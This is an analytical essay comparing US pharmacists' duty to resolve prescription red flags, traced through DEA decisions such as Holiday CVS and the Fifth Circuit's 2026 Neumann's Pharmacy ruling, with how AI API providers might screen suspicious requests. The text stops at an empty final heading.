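# Pharmacists' red flag duty as a model for screening requests to AI providers

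## How prescriptions are checked and how AI requests are served

A controlled substance is a drug, such as an opioid painkiller, that US law allows only registered businesses and professionals to supply because people can abuse it. Pharmacists must not knowingly fill an invalid prescription for one. For decades the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that registers suppliers and can revoke their registration, interpreted that prohibition as a wider duty. It held that pharmacists also had to notice signs that a prescription might be invalid, which regulators call red flags, and find a legitimate explanation for them before dispensing the drug.

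Companies that sell access to AI models have a loosely similar problem. They answer requests from people they never meet. Most of these people want something ordinary, but a few of the requests help somebody do harm. The question is whether such a company could have a duty like the pharmacist's, covering both single suspicious requests and patterns across many requests.

### The closed chain of drug supply

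Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970 and repealed nearly all earlier federal drug laws. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a legal overview for members of Congress, describes two competing aims: giving patients access to controlled drugs for medical use, and protecting the public from diversion, the movement of legal drugs out of medical channels into illicit use. The Act sorts these drugs into five schedules by medical use and potential for abuse, with the strictest rules for Schedule I. Most medicines are not in any schedule. The DEA estimated in 2010 that 10% to 11% of American prescriptions were for controlled substances.

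To prevent diversion, the Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors, hospitals, pharmacies and prescribers to register with the DEA, and a registered business may buy controlled drugs only from another one. Patients don't have to register, but they need a valid prescription. *Hospital Diversion Updates from DEA Diversion Control*, a presentation by Conner, a DEA staff coordinator, puts the number of registrants at 2,226,378 in December 2025. Registrants must keep records for at least two years, and orders for drugs in Schedules I and II need a special federal form or its electronic equivalent. Investigators arrive unannounced, watch the staff count the stock and compare the count with the records. A pharmacy that discovers a theft or a significant loss must tell the DEA in writing within one business day.

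Records track a bottle of oxycodone from the factory to the pharmacy shelf. The recordkeeping ends when the patient leaves with the tablets, so the pharmacy counter is the last point where a registered business can keep the drug from being diverted to nonmedical use.

The opioid crisis showed how much could go wrong inside this system. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts about 806,000 opioid overdose deaths from 1999 to 2023 and divides them into three waves. Increased prescribing in the 1990s began the first, heroin drove the second from 2010, and illegally made fentanyl drove the third from 2013. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) estimates that opioid deaths fell from 55,296 in 2024 to 44,564 in 2025. For all drugs, the CDC predicts 67,798 deaths in the twelve months to March 2026, a drop of 12.3%. However, Jennings (2026),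 in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, found increases in 430 counties. Pharmacies don't dispense illegal fentanyl, so even perfect checking there could now prevent a smaller share of deaths than it could have in 2000.

### The text of the pharmacist's duty

The duty rests on a single paragraph of federal regulation, 21 C.F.R. 1306.04(a), which dates from 1971. The paragraph is three sentences long in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, where it appears under *Purpose of issue of prescription*.

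Under the opening sentence, a prescription is effective only if it has "a legitimate medical purpose" and comes from a practitioner "acting in the usual course of his professional practice." Both conditions concern the prescriber, so a perfectly completed form can still be invalid, for instance because the doctor sold it for cash without examining the patient.

The next sentence makes the prescriber responsible for proper prescribing and dispensing, then adds that "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription." The paragraph does not define "corresponding." It could mean that a pharmacist must not go along with a prescriber whom the pharmacist knows to be corrupt. It could also mean that the pharmacist must check the prescriber's work, which is a much larger job.

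Under the last sentence, an order that a practitioner issues outside the usual course of treatment or legitimate research is not legally a prescription. The penalties of the drug laws apply to whoever issued it and to "the person knowingly filling such a purported prescription." A pharmacist who knowingly fills such an order is supplying a controlled drug without the prescription that would make the supply lawful.

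In *Neumann's Pharmacy, L.L.C. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, Willett (2026), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, read the paragraph as setting three conditions for a violation: the pharmacist filled a prescription, the prescription was invalid, and the pharmacist acted knowingly. Validity depends on what the prescriber did when issuing the prescription, so a careless pharmacist who fills a valid one does not break this rule, though other rules may apply. How much the pharmacist must know is disputed, because the DEA had long held that "reason to know" was enough.

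The paragraph does not mention red flags or tell the pharmacist to telephone anyone, write anything down or alert the authorities. The DEA added those expectations through its decisions in individual cases and its guidance.

### Who can punish a pharmacy

The DEA's own sanctions start with a letter of admonition. Conner also lists a memorandum of agreement, civil fines, an order to show cause, an immediate suspension order and criminal prosecution. An order to show cause requires the pharmacy to explain why it should keep its registration. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and makes a recommendation, the head of the DEA decides, and the pharmacy can ask a federal appeals court to set the decision aside.

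The DEA decides whether to revoke a pharmacy's registration based on the public interest. The Act requires it to consider five factors: the state licensing board's recommendation, the pharmacy's experience with controlled drugs, any drug convictions, its compliance with drug laws, and other conduct that may threaten public health and safety. A pharmacy without a registration cannot dispense controlled substances, which make up roughly a tenth of the prescription market. It can still sell other medicines, such as antibiotics, but patients who need several medicines may well get all of them elsewhere.

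Breaches of the registration rules are generally not crimes, according to the Congressional Research Service, but breaches of the Act's trafficking provisions can bring long prison sentences. State boards separately control the licenses of pharmacies and pharmacists. Their decisions also affect federal registration, since the DEA registers only pharmacies that their state has authorized to dispense.

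Patients and families can also sue for negligence under state law, and cities, counties and states have sued manufacturers, distributors and pharmacy chains over the wider costs of the opioid crisis. In San Francisco's suit against the opioid maker Purdue Pharma and other companies, the defense put the DEA's *Pharmacist's Manual* (2020) into evidence. The manual opens with a notice, useful to defendants, that guidance documents of its kind are not binding.

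These routes can lead to different parties. The Act registers pharmacies, not pharmacists, but the corresponding responsibility rests on the individual who fills the prescription. McGuireWoods' *Pharmacist Has Key Role in Assessing “Legitimate Medical Purpose”*, a law firm's alert to clients, warns that the company is also directly liable and that interfering with its pharmacists' judgment can be expensive.

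### The path of an AI request

Suppose a company sells a study app for chemistry students. When a student types a question, the company's server adds its own instructions, and perhaps the earlier conversation, and sends everything to an AI model through an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. The request includes a secret key that identifies the company's account. The API provider, the company that runs the model, checks the key and the account's usage limits. Automatic filters may screen the request, the answer or both. The provider returns the model's answer with a count of the text processed, and the app shows the answer to the student. This usually takes seconds, and ordinarily no employee of the provider reads the request or the answer.

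In *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, Ansari (2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it or builds it into a product, and the end user who asks the questions. One company can fill more than one role, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, where users have accounts with the provider itself. In the chemistry example, the student has an account with the app, and the provider's customer is the app company. Either the student or the app company may count as the requester, depending on who is behind the suspicious request. Some customers also buy access through a cloud company such as Amazon, which adds another party between the developer and the end user.

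At sign-up, the provider learns who holds the account and how they pay. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all authenticate their API customers and can trace requests to an account. This falls short of a full know-your-customer check, which would verify who the customer is and what they intend, although Anthropic does collect identity documents in defined circumstances. When a request arrives, the provider's systems receive its full content, including the instructions the app company added. They also record its time and size, because customers pay by the amount of text processed. Over weeks, the provider can see from these records how an account's use changes in amount and character.

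| | API customer (the app company) | API provider, as it serves the request | API provider afterwards, if it keeps no content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the end user is | Often, if the app requires an account | Only if the customer passes it on | No |
| Account holder and payment | Its own | Yes | Yes |
| Text of the request and answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Volume and timing | For its own users | For every account it serves | In billing and usage records |
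| What the user does with the answer | Rarely | No | No |

The last column matters because providers delete content, and some business customers arrange for them never to store it. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets customers opt for less. Without content, a provider that receives a warning about an account can see that it sent, say, forty thousand requests in March, but not what they were about. A filter can still judge each request as it passes, but nobody can later read a hundred of them side by side, which is often how a person would recognize a pattern. A pharmacy, by comparison, must be able to show an inspector two years of dispensing records.

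Scale also makes customer checks harder. Proposals for know-your-customer rules in AI began with the sale of computing power for training models. Ansari points out that those customers are large, identifiable and committed to long-running jobs. API requests are small and numerous, and software often generates them. Monitoring them intrudes more on privacy, since each one may contain something a person wrote in confidence.

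### Noticing, resolving, refusing and reporting

Screening covers four acts that can happen separately. Noticing is becoming aware of a red flag. A pharmacist might notice that a patient uses insurance for every prescription except the opioid, and an API provider might notice that an account holder who claims to teach chemistry keeps asking about one toxic compound. Resolving a red flag is finding out, before serving the request, whether there is a legitimate explanation. McGuireWoods recommends that pharmacists ask the prescriber and write down their reason for filling or declining the prescription. A provider might ask the customer what the product does and who uses it.

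Refusing means that the pharmacist returns the prescription unfilled, or that the provider blocks the answer or closes the account. Reporting means telling someone outside the pharmacy or provider, such as the police, the DEA or a state board.

Any of these can occur without the others. A pharmacist who turns away everyone with a red flag has refused without resolving any of the flags, which protects the pharmacist but may leave a patient in pain. A provider that closes an account and tells no one has noticed and refused, but the user can go elsewhere. The legal duties are separate too. Section 1306.04(a) punishes knowingly filling an invalid prescription, while other rules govern reporting. These include the deadline for reporting thefts and the requirement that suppliers tell the DEA about suspicious orders, meaning pharmacy orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency.

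### A request with no prescriber

The most visible difference between pharmacists and AI providers is in what they receive. According to DEA slides from 2018, a prescription for a Schedule II drug must carry the prescriber's name, registered address, DEA registration number and signature, along with the drug, strength, quantity and directions. The signature shows the pharmacist that a licensed person has taken responsibility for this drug going to this patient, and it identifies someone to call when something looks wrong. Under the regulation, a prescription's validity also depends on whether the prescriber acted in the usual course of professional practice.

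An AI request has no such signature. No one has examined the student who asks about a toxic compound or vouched for the student's purpose, and no profession has a usual course of practice for asking questions. The app company is the nearest substitute for a prescriber. It has accepted the provider's terms and may know its users, but it does not approve each question and has no professional license to lose if one leads to harm.

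A signature can mislead. Conner reports that fraudulent electronic prescriptions increased between 2021 and 2023, some of them issued with stolen practitioner identities. A corrupt doctor can also put a genuine signature on an improper prescription. Even then, the pharmacist can check the account of a named, registered person. An API provider with doubts about a request can write to its customer, but the customer may know only the end user's email address and may be the one misusing the model.

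## Holiday CVS: how unresolved red flags became a violation

The DEA's *Holiday CVS* decision (2012), one of the most detailed on red flags, ended the registrations of two CVS stores in Sanford, Florida.

Florida was then the center of the American trade in prescription opioids. Its "pill mills" were pain clinics whose doctors prescribed oxycodone with little regard for medical need. A DEA investigator testified that 98 of the 100 doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone in the country in 2010 worked in Florida. That year the state restricted doctors' direct sales of these drugs to patients who paid out of pocket, so the clinics' customers began taking their prescriptions to ordinary pharmacies.

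CVS noticed the increase and asked the DEA for a meeting, held in December 2010. Investigators described signs such as long journeys, cash payments and groups of patients with the same prescriptions and diagnoses. They also said that calling a doctor's office to confirm that the doctor had written a prescription was not enough, and CVS's representatives agreed. In October 2011 the DEA inspected both stores. It suspended their registrations in February 2012, and after a hearing an administrative law judge recommended revocation. Michele Leonhart, the head of the DEA, adopted the recommendation that August.

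### What the stores dispensed

The government relied on CVS's dispensing records and on an expert, Paul Doering, an emeritus professor of pharmacy at the University of Florida. On August 11, 2010, one store filled oxycodone prescriptions for six people from Kentucky. All six paid cash and had prescriptions from the same doctor in West Palm Beach, roughly 200 miles from the store. Five received 180 tablets of the 30 mg strength. Three lived in the same town, and two of those shared a surname and a street address. Eight days later the other store filled 180-tablet prescriptions from one Palm Beach County doctor for four more Kentucky residents.

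Another set of prescriptions came from a doctor in Longwood, Florida. On December 23, 2010, four of this doctor's patients, two at each store, received exactly the same drugs: 168 tablets of oxycodone 30 mg, 56 of oxycodone 15 mg, and 56 of the anxiety drug alprazolam. Doering saw no sense in the second oxycodone prescription, because the 30 mg tablets have a groove and break easily in half.

Staff interviews showed how much the pharmacists had noticed. At one store, the chief pharmacist set a daily limit on oxycodone prescriptions, and once the store reached it, staff told customers the drug was out of stock. She said she kept some tablets back for her "real pain patients." When an investigator suggested that other customers might be selling their pills, she answered, "I know." She also said she had no training in diagnosis and that a pharmacy should be able to trust a licensed, registered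 doctor. At the other store, customers asked for "blues," a street name for one manufacturer's 30 mg oxycodone tablets, and the chief pharmacist did not find this suspicious. The first pharmacist's "I know" comes close to showing actual knowledge, so the case is less useful for judging pharmacists who simply missed something.

Some of the prescriptions were invalid simply because the doctor's DEA registration had expired or been revoked. Dr. Anthony Wicks's registration expired on May 31, 2011, but the stores filled 55 of his oxycodone prescriptions over the next six weeks. The DEA revoked Dr. Ronald Lynch's registration in January 2011 for prescribing without a legitimate medical purpose. The stores filled 45 of his prescriptions after that, some as late as September.

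CVS replied that its pharmacists relied on company software, which took its data from an outside vendor. But the vendor collected government data weekly and updated CVS weekly, so the delay could explain only about two weeks of mistakes, and they continued for six months. The DEA had also published the order against Lynch in the government's official journal, which legally counts as notice. Leonhart held that the Lynch prescriptions alone were enough to make out a case for revocation.

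### Flags that no inquiry could resolve

Doering named several red flags: cash payment, the distance between patient and prescriber, certain drug combinations, and a doctor who writes the same prescription for everyone. He gave cash very little weight by itself and said that suspicion grows as flags accumulate.

A pharmacist can resolve some flags quickly by checking the customer's identity card or calling the doctor to find out whether a prescription is forged. Doering argued that neither step helps when the doctor is part of the scheme, because a doctor who sells prescriptions will confirm them. He said that no explanation or note on the prescription would have changed his mind about the customers from Kentucky and Tennessee.

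CVS's expert, David Brushwood, who taught at the same college, agreed that long distances, identical prescriptions, and oxycodone combined with alprazolam were red flags, and that a call to the prescriber would not always resolve them. But he did not agree that any of them were impossible to resolve. He said the pharmacists might have known these patients or had useful conversations with them, and that he could not judge their work without the patient profiles in CVS's computers. This did not persuade the judge, because Brushwood believed he could have had the profiles but never asked for them.

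The DEA's evidence that the prescriptions were invalid was still indirect. No patient or prescriber testified, and Doering inferred invalidity from the circumstances. The inference is strong for the six Kentuckians who had prescriptions from the same distant doctor. The DEA's 2011 decision to revoke the registration of Jack Danton, another of the South Florida prescribers, also gave the inference some support.

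### Why CVS's objections failed

CVS attacked Doering's method because he had examined only about 50 of more than 25,000 prescriptions, working from spreadsheets the government selected and without seeing the paper originals. It also pointed out that he had testified only for the government, in roughly 75 cases. Leonhart answered that nothing on the originals could have changed Doering's opinion and that testifying for only one side does not prove bias. Brushwood had testified only for defendants.

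Fifty prescriptions cannot show how common violations were at the two stores. This did not affect the outcome, since the DEA does not excuse unlawful dispensing just because a pharmacy filled far more prescriptions lawfully.

CVS's more serious objection was that the DEA had to prove that its pharmacists failed to resolve the flags, but the judge had instead expected CVS to prove that they succeeded. Leonhart's answer relied on Doering's opinion. If no inquiry could have resolved a flag, proving that the flag existed also proves that it went unresolved. On this reasoning, the government does not have to show what the pharmacist did, and the outcome depends heavily on which expert the judge believes.

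CVS also pointed out that it had retrained staff, replaced both chief pharmacists and stopped filling Schedule II prescriptions from 22 Florida doctors. But the DEA requires a registered business to admit its misconduct as well as correct it, and CVS had not admitted its misconduct. Its vice president explained the replacements by saying that the new chief pharmacists "would not be distracted by these events." Leonhart also refused to limit the sanction to oxycodone, so both stores lost their authority to dispense any controlled substance.

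The government wanted to use the stores' large and growing purchases of oxycodone as evidence, but the judge excluded the totals and Leonhart agreed. She held that under section 1306.04(a), the DEA must point to a specific prescription that a pharmacist filled while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was invalid. Company-wide records became central only in later litigation against pharmacy chains.

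### From proof of knowledge to a duty to ask

Leonhart described the law as settled for more than thirty years. The earliest case she relied on was *United States v. Hayes* (1979), in which a federal appeals court rejected a pharmacist's challenge. The court said that a prescriber's confirmation is evidence that the pharmacist did not know a prescription was improper, but "not an insurance policy" against a finding that the pharmacist did know. A year later, in *United States v. Seelig*, another appeals court let jurors infer knowledge when pharmacists had deliberately closed their eyes to the obvious. This is willful blindness, which means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding finding out for certain.

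Both passages are about proving what a pharmacist knew. Neither makes it a violation simply to fail to ask.

The DEA went further in its own decisions. In *Medic-Aid Pharmacy* (1990), it held that a pharmacist must not fill a prescription when he "knows or has reason to know" that it is invalid. This standard is objective, so a pharmacist who noticed no problem can still violate it if a reasonable professional would have noticed one. In *Bertolino* (1990), the DEA held that a pharmacist must question a prescription when the circumstances would make a reasonable professional suspicious. *Medicine Shoppe-Jonesborough* (2008) repeated the *Medic-Aid* standard and applied the responsibility to the pharmacy as a business, although the regulation names only the pharmacist. In *East Main Street Pharmacy* (2010), the DEA asked what a reasonable pharmacist would find suspicious and, relying on expert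 testimony, treated the distance customers traveled as a red flag.

The judge in *Holiday CVS* drew these decisions together into three things that the government must prove:

1. The pharmacy dispensed a controlled substance.
2. The pharmacy recognized a red flag, or should have, by the time it dispensed the drug.
3. The pharmacy did not conclusively resolve the flag before dispensing.

The regulation punishes knowingly filling an invalid prescription, but this list accepts an unresolved flag in place of proof that the pharmacist knew or that the prescription was invalid. A federal appeals court rejected the reason-to-know standard in 2026. The list also affects patients, because a pharmacist who refuses to dispense can never violate it.

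### The common flags and their innocent explanations

Every common flag has an ordinary explanation, and several of these came up at the CVS hearing.

| Red flag | Why it is suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long distance between patient, doctor and pharmacy | The patient may be looking for a doctor or pharmacy that asks few questions | The patient is traveling, has moved, or sees a distant specialist |
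| Cash payment | It avoids insurers' computer checks, which can reject duplicate prescriptions | The patient has no insurance, or the insurer won't cover the drug |
| Drug cocktail, such as an opioid with a sedative and a muscle relaxant | People who misuse drugs seek the combination, which raises the risk of overdose | The patient has pain, anxiety and muscle spasms |
| Identical prescriptions from one doctor | The doctor may not be treating patients as individuals | The doctor sees many similar patients and keeps to a combination that has worked |
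| Several patients at one address | One person may be organizing the group | They are relatives, or they live in a large building |
| Early refill | The patient may be taking too much or selling tablets | The patient lost the tablets or is about to travel, or the doctor raised the dose |

The records behind a red flag can easily mislead. CVS's statistical witness examined one address that 15 oxycodone customers had given and found that it was a complex of about 160 apartments. The "cash" label was misleading too, because CVS's records used it for any customer who paid the full retail price, even by credit card.

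Some explanations do not fit the facts. When CVS's lawyers suggested that distant customers might have been on vacation, Doering replied that the quantities suited chronic pain, not an injury such as a leg broken on a trip. He considered the circumstances together, as DEA practice requires. The six Kentucky customers could have explained the cash or the shared address, but probably not all the circumstances combined.

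The CVS case did not involve early refills. Florida's pharmacy rules cover related warning signs, including frequent loss of controlled drugs and taking more than the prescribed amount.

### The duty to write it down

In 2012 a written record was good practice, but the judge's test did not require one. Doering said it was customary to write notes on the back of a prescription, and CVS's December 2010 guidelines required staff to record calls to prescribers there. In later cases the DEA gave much more weight to missing notes, and it based the requirement on state law.

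The DEA's *Gulf Med Pharmacy; Decision and Order* (2021) concerned a pharmacy in Cape Coral, Florida. Florida requires pharmacies to keep patient records that document how they resolved red flags. The DEA argued that breaking the state's prescription review rules also breaks federal drug law. Its expert read the prescriptions and patient profiles from 2017 to 2019 and found no sign that the pharmacists had addressed the flags. In effect, a missing note served as evidence that nobody had asked about the flag. After a seven-day hearing, the judge recommended against the pharmacy, and the head of the DEA rejected the pharmacy's objections and adopted the recommendation with minor changes.

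The charges against Gulf Med also included some less familiar flags, one of them pharmacological. Patients with chronic pain usually take most of their opioid in a long-acting form, with small doses of a short-acting one for sudden pain. One Gulf Med patient was prescribed the reverse, with a short-acting opioid equal to 128 mg of morphine a day and a long-acting one equal to only 30 mg.

Another flag was the pharmacy's own prices. Nearby pharmacies charged about $1.60 for a 30 mg oxycodone tablet, and the DEA alleged that Gulf Med charged inflated prices. The argument was that a customer who pays far above the market rate probably can't fill the prescription elsewhere, as a patient with a valid one could. Because the pharmacy sets its own prices, this flag is better evidence of actual knowledge than a customer's address.

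In October 2025 the DEA published its decision against Pharmacy Place, a Houston pharmacy (Federal Register, 2025). Texas rules list red flags and require pharmacists to settle any question with the prescriber before dispensing. The pharmacist must then record the date, the name of the person who gave the prescriber's instructions, the relevant information and the pharmacist's own initials. The DEA concluded that without this record, a pharmacy cannot later rely on an oral account that it resolved the flag.

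Over about thirteen months, Pharmacy Place supplied nine people with about 5,463 tablets of an opioid and a muscle relaxant on prescriptions from one practitioner. All nine paid cash. Three people at one address received about 4,642 tablets of the same two drugs in eleven months, also on one practitioner's prescriptions. The DEA found that the pharmacy had filled these prescriptions "knowingly." It based this finding on the examination that Texas pharmacists must pass on these rules, and on earlier decisions that inferred actual knowledge or willful blindness from similar flags.

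Because the pharmacy did not ask for a hearing and its lawyers sent a written denial without any evidence, the Federal Register decision is weak support for the inference of knowledge. It is better evidence of how much a pharmacy depends on its notes, since a compliant pharmacy would have had a record for each flag.

### Did pharmacists have fair notice?

The main criticism of the red flag standard is that no federal regulation lists the flags or specifies how a pharmacist must document them, so pharmacists learn the standard when the DEA punishes somebody. CVS made this complaint in 2012, saying that no case, earlier decision or published guidance supported the idea of an unresolvable flag, and that its pharmacists had done what the published sources recommended. A Florida rule directed pharmacists to contact the prescriber and check identification when they saw any two of five listed signs.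 An appendix to the DEA's manual gave similar advice.

Leonhart replied that courts had warned since *Hayes* that calling the prescriber might not be enough. The DEA had also discussed drug cocktails and long-distance travel in published decisions. In her view, the Kentucky prescriptions were so suspicious that only someone "deliberately ignorant" would fill them. The judge added that under CVS's reading of the law, a pharmacist who actually knew of a crime could comply by checking a card and calling the corrupt doctor. Both experts accepted that no published list was complete and that pharmacists had to use professional judgment.

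The dates weaken part of this reply, because the stores filled the Kentucky prescriptions in August 2010, before the DEA published *East Main Street* in late October and met CVS in December. Only one of the decisions that Leonhart cited on both travel and cocktails came before that August, and it concerned a doctor. But the manual appendix that CVS put into evidence listed several signs of an invalid prescription, including people from outside the community and groups who arrive together with similar prescriptions from one doctor. CVS therefore had a weak claim to be surprised that the Kentucky customers raised red flags, but a better claim to be surprised that a flag could be impossible to resolve.

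The complaint is stronger in less extreme cases. The CVS customers had prescriptions from doctors about 200 miles away, whereas in *Gulf Med* the DEA counted round trips of 41 to 48 miles as a red flag. A rural patient might travel that far to see any specialist, and the federal regulation gives no distance. Texas publishes both a list of red flags and a documentation rule while still telling pharmacists to judge the circumstances as a whole, but its list sets no mileage threshold.

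## Neumann's Pharmacy: what a pharmacist must know

On February 13, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi, rejected the reason-to-know standard behind the *Holiday CVS* test. The case concerned Neumann's Pharmacy in Tallulah, Louisiana, which Laura Neumann, a pharmacist since 1995, bought in 2014 and ran herself. Its dispensing differed greatly from that of the Florida stores, which had customers from Kentucky. The DEA based its case on three patients and on prescriptions the pharmacy had filled for Neumann.

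The DEA began investigating after a tip about Neumann's own prescriptions. It issued an order to show cause in September 2023, and an administrative law judge recommended revocation after a two-day hearing. Anne Milgram, then head of the DEA, adopted the recommendation in January 2025 and gave her reasons in *Neumann's Pharmacy, LLC; Decision and Order* (2025).

### Three patients and the owner's father

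Neumann's father, a doctor whom the records call T.N., wrote most of the prescriptions at issue.

In July, October and December 2021, the patient C.E. received the opioid hydrocodone and the sedative clonazepam within the same week. This combination is a drug cocktail, a common red flag. Neumann testified that she had read the diagnosis codes on the prescriptions and talked with C.E., who had shoulder pain and anxiety and was between specialists. She wrote none of this down. Her lawyers pointed out that C.E.'s insurer had paid without objection, but the DEA thought this proved little.

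J.H.R. received hydrocodone and the sedative alprazolam every month from September 2020 to January 2022. Neumann had asked her father about the combination in 2015 and marked her resolution in code on the back of three prescriptions from that year. The DEA refused to apply those notes to prescriptions written five years later. The DEA's expert, the Oklahoma pharmacist DiGi Graham, said a resolution carries over only to refills, and the law does not allow hydrocodone refills. The pharmacy produced no records for the years in between, although its own expert had asked its lawyer for them.

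A second red flag was that from March to September 2021 J.H.R. paid for her controlled drugs out of pocket, while insurance apparently covered her other medicines. Neumann said that J.H.R. had lost her job and her insurance. This does not fit the payment records, because a patient without insurance would have paid for everything herself. The pharmacy's expert suggested that J.H.R. had used a discount card for the other medicines, but nothing in the file supported that.

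S.W. received diazepam, another sedative, six times in 2020 and 2021, together with three products containing the sedative butalbital, one of which also contained codeine. Graham saw no reason to use three butalbital products at once. Neumann said her father had told her that each was for a particular type of headache, and that S.W. had told her she alternated them. S.W. paid for everything herself because she lived in the United Kingdom and had no American insurance. Neumann had no notes of these conversations either.

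The pharmacy also filled three prescriptions that T.N. wrote for Neumann, in February 2020 and March 2021. Louisiana bars doctors from prescribing controlled substances to their children except in emergencies. Neumann accepted at the hearing that the prescriptions were unlawful, but said she had believed in good faith that they were valid and that another local pharmacy had filled them too.

The judge gave Neumann's testimony little weight, partly because she contradicted herself about whether pharmacists had to document red flags. The file does not show whether she resolved the flags at the time or found explanations later. The DEA treated the missing notes as decisive. "We document, or it doesn't happen," Graham testified. Milgram added that enforcement would be impractical if a plausible after-the-fact explanation could defeat a case.

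That worry is reasonable, but the missing notes are evidence only about the pharmacist. The DEA did not show that the three patients lacked the conditions their doctors were treating, or that anyone diverted any of the tablets. When the pharmacy objected, Milgram answered that the government "need not prove" that the prescriptions lacked a medical purpose, only that the pharmacy had failed to make sure they had one.

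### Why the DEA lost on section 1306.04(a)

The appeals court left the DEA's factual findings in place, as it must when substantial evidence supports them. The DEA also has wide discretion over registrations, but an agency has to follow its own regulations. Willett, writing for all three judges, concluded that the DEA had not.

Section 1306.04(a) punishes a pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription. Neumann's did not dispute filling these prescriptions, so the questions were whether they were invalid and what Neumann had to know.

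A prescription's validity depends on what the prescriber did, but the administrative law judge and Milgram had looked only at the pharmacy's conduct. Neither had asked whether the prescriptions were proper when the doctor wrote them. The court concluded that without a finding on that point, the DEA had not established a violation.

The dispute was over how much of the sentence "knowingly" covers. If it covers only the act of filling, a pharmacist who hands over tablets on purpose has acted knowingly, even if she believes the prescription is valid. On the broader reading, she must also know that the prescription is invalid.

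Willett began with the grammar of "knowingly." In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a law against knowingly using another person's identification requires the defendant to know that it belongs to someone else. The justices gave the example of a child who "knowingly takes a toy that belongs to his sibling." Listeners would assume that the child knows whose toy it is. In the same way, a person who knowingly fills an invalid prescription knows that it is invalid.

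Criminal law supported this reading. A violation of section 1306.04(a) is often a felony, and courts presume that prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind for each element of a crime. Willett also turned to *Hayes*, which the DEA had long cited in its favor. The *Hayes* court had treated a doctor's confirmation as evidence of what the pharmacist knew, which would be irrelevant if knowledge did not matter. Willett acknowledged that the passage was not part of what *Hayes* decided.

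Willett's argument is stronger for the regulation's last sentence than for its middle one. The middle sentence gives the pharmacist a "corresponding responsibility" for proper dispensing and does not contain the word "knowingly," so it could support a duty to check. He read the paragraph as a whole and did not discuss this possibility. In his favor, the regulation mentions penalties only in the last sentence.

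The government's lawyers replied that the DEA's standard amounted to willful blindness. Willett disagreed, relying on *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case. To be willfully blind, a person must actually suspect the truth, whereas a person can have "reason to know" without ever suspecting anything.

The lawyers also argued that the statute on revoking registrations does not mention knowledge. Willett called this a red herring because a court judges an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave, and one of the DEA's reasons was a violation of section 1306.04(a).

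### Careless pharmacists and drug dealers

The DEA had also relied on a companion rule, section 1306.06, which requires pharmacists to fill prescriptions in the usual course of professional practice. The agency equated that practice with the standard of care, meaning what Louisiana expects of a competent pharmacist. On that view, a pharmacist who fails to document a red flag has broken federal law as well as state rules.

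Willett traced the phrase to the Harrison Act, a 1914 law on opium and coca. The Supreme Court had read it in that law to mean genuine medical practice in good faith. He concluded that a pharmacist who fills prescriptions in good faith as part of a real pharmacy business stays within professional practice, even if she does it badly. Otherwise every act of negligence under state law would become a federal felony.

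Willett found support in *United States v. Moore* (1975), in which the Supreme Court held that a registered doctor could be convicted as a drug trafficker. Moore admitted that he had not followed generally accepted medical practices, but the Court reasoned that his registration allowed him to act only "as a physician." Willett inferred that a doctor who falls short of those practices while still acting as a physician remains protected. This inference is fair, but the Court did not decide the case of a merely careless doctor, and Moore's departures from accepted practice were part of the evidence that he had stopped acting as a physician.

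In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that once a doctor charged with unlawful prescribing produces evidence of being authorized to prescribe, prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorized. The Fifth Circuit's requirement for pharmacists closely resembles this one, although *Ruan* was a criminal case and the DEA needs less proof to revoke a registration. Willett could have cited the majority opinion to support his conclusion on knowledge, but he cited only Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion, for the history of "professional practice" and the warning about felonies. Alito agreed with the result but not with the majority's reasoning, so those quotations do not carry the authority of the Court's holding.

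The finding about Neumann's own prescriptions failed too, because Louisiana's ban applies to the physicians who write prescriptions, not the pharmacies that fill them. The DEA had treated Neumann's ignorance of the ban as an aggravating factor, but the court considered it a reason she could not have violated section 1306.04(a).

### What the DEA can still do

The pharmacy asked the court to end the case. Willett canceled the revocation but sent the case back to the DEA, which could still revoke the registration under a correct reading of its rules or on another of the five public-interest factors. He wrote that the DEA "may pursue stricter standards through lawful means."

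Normally that would mean proposing a new regulation, taking comments and publishing a final version. The DEA did this with *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), a rule on prescribing controlled drugs after remote consultations. It proposed the rule in January 2025 and published the final version in December 2026, with new reporting duties for pharmacies that take effect in 2028. The DEA could propose a duty to resolve and document red flags in the same way. That would also partly answer the complaint about fair notice, since pharmacists could read the requirement before the DEA enforced it.

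The court did not decide whether willful blindness is enough for a violation. Harris Beach Murtha's *Fifth Circuit Limits DEA Use of Red Flags in Pharmacist Liability*, a law firm's note, treats it as still sufficient. Goodwin's *Fifth Circuit Adopts Narrow Interpretation of Two Critical DEA Regulations* (2026) describes the question as open, which is closer to the opinion because Willett wrote only "even if willful blindness satisfies" the regulation. The DEA is in a position to argue that willful blindness is enough. In its order against Pine Pharmacy (Federal Register, 2026), issued in January, a month before the ruling, the agency accepted that the government must prove a pharmacist's state of mind. It quoted the *Bertolino* decision, under which a pharmacist may not "intentionally close his eyes" to a prescription's real purpose.

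The court also did not explain what evidence would prove that a prescription was invalid. Hull and Palmer (2026), in *Surprise! Fifth Circuit Rejects DEA's Longstanding Interpretation of a Pharmacist's "Corresponding Responsibility"*, expect proving this to be a heavy burden for the government. The difficulty depends on the case. A court might accept the expert's inference about the six Kentucky customers in *Holiday CVS*, but similar reasoning would be weak for C.E., a patient with shoulder pain whose insurer paid.

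### Conflict with other courts

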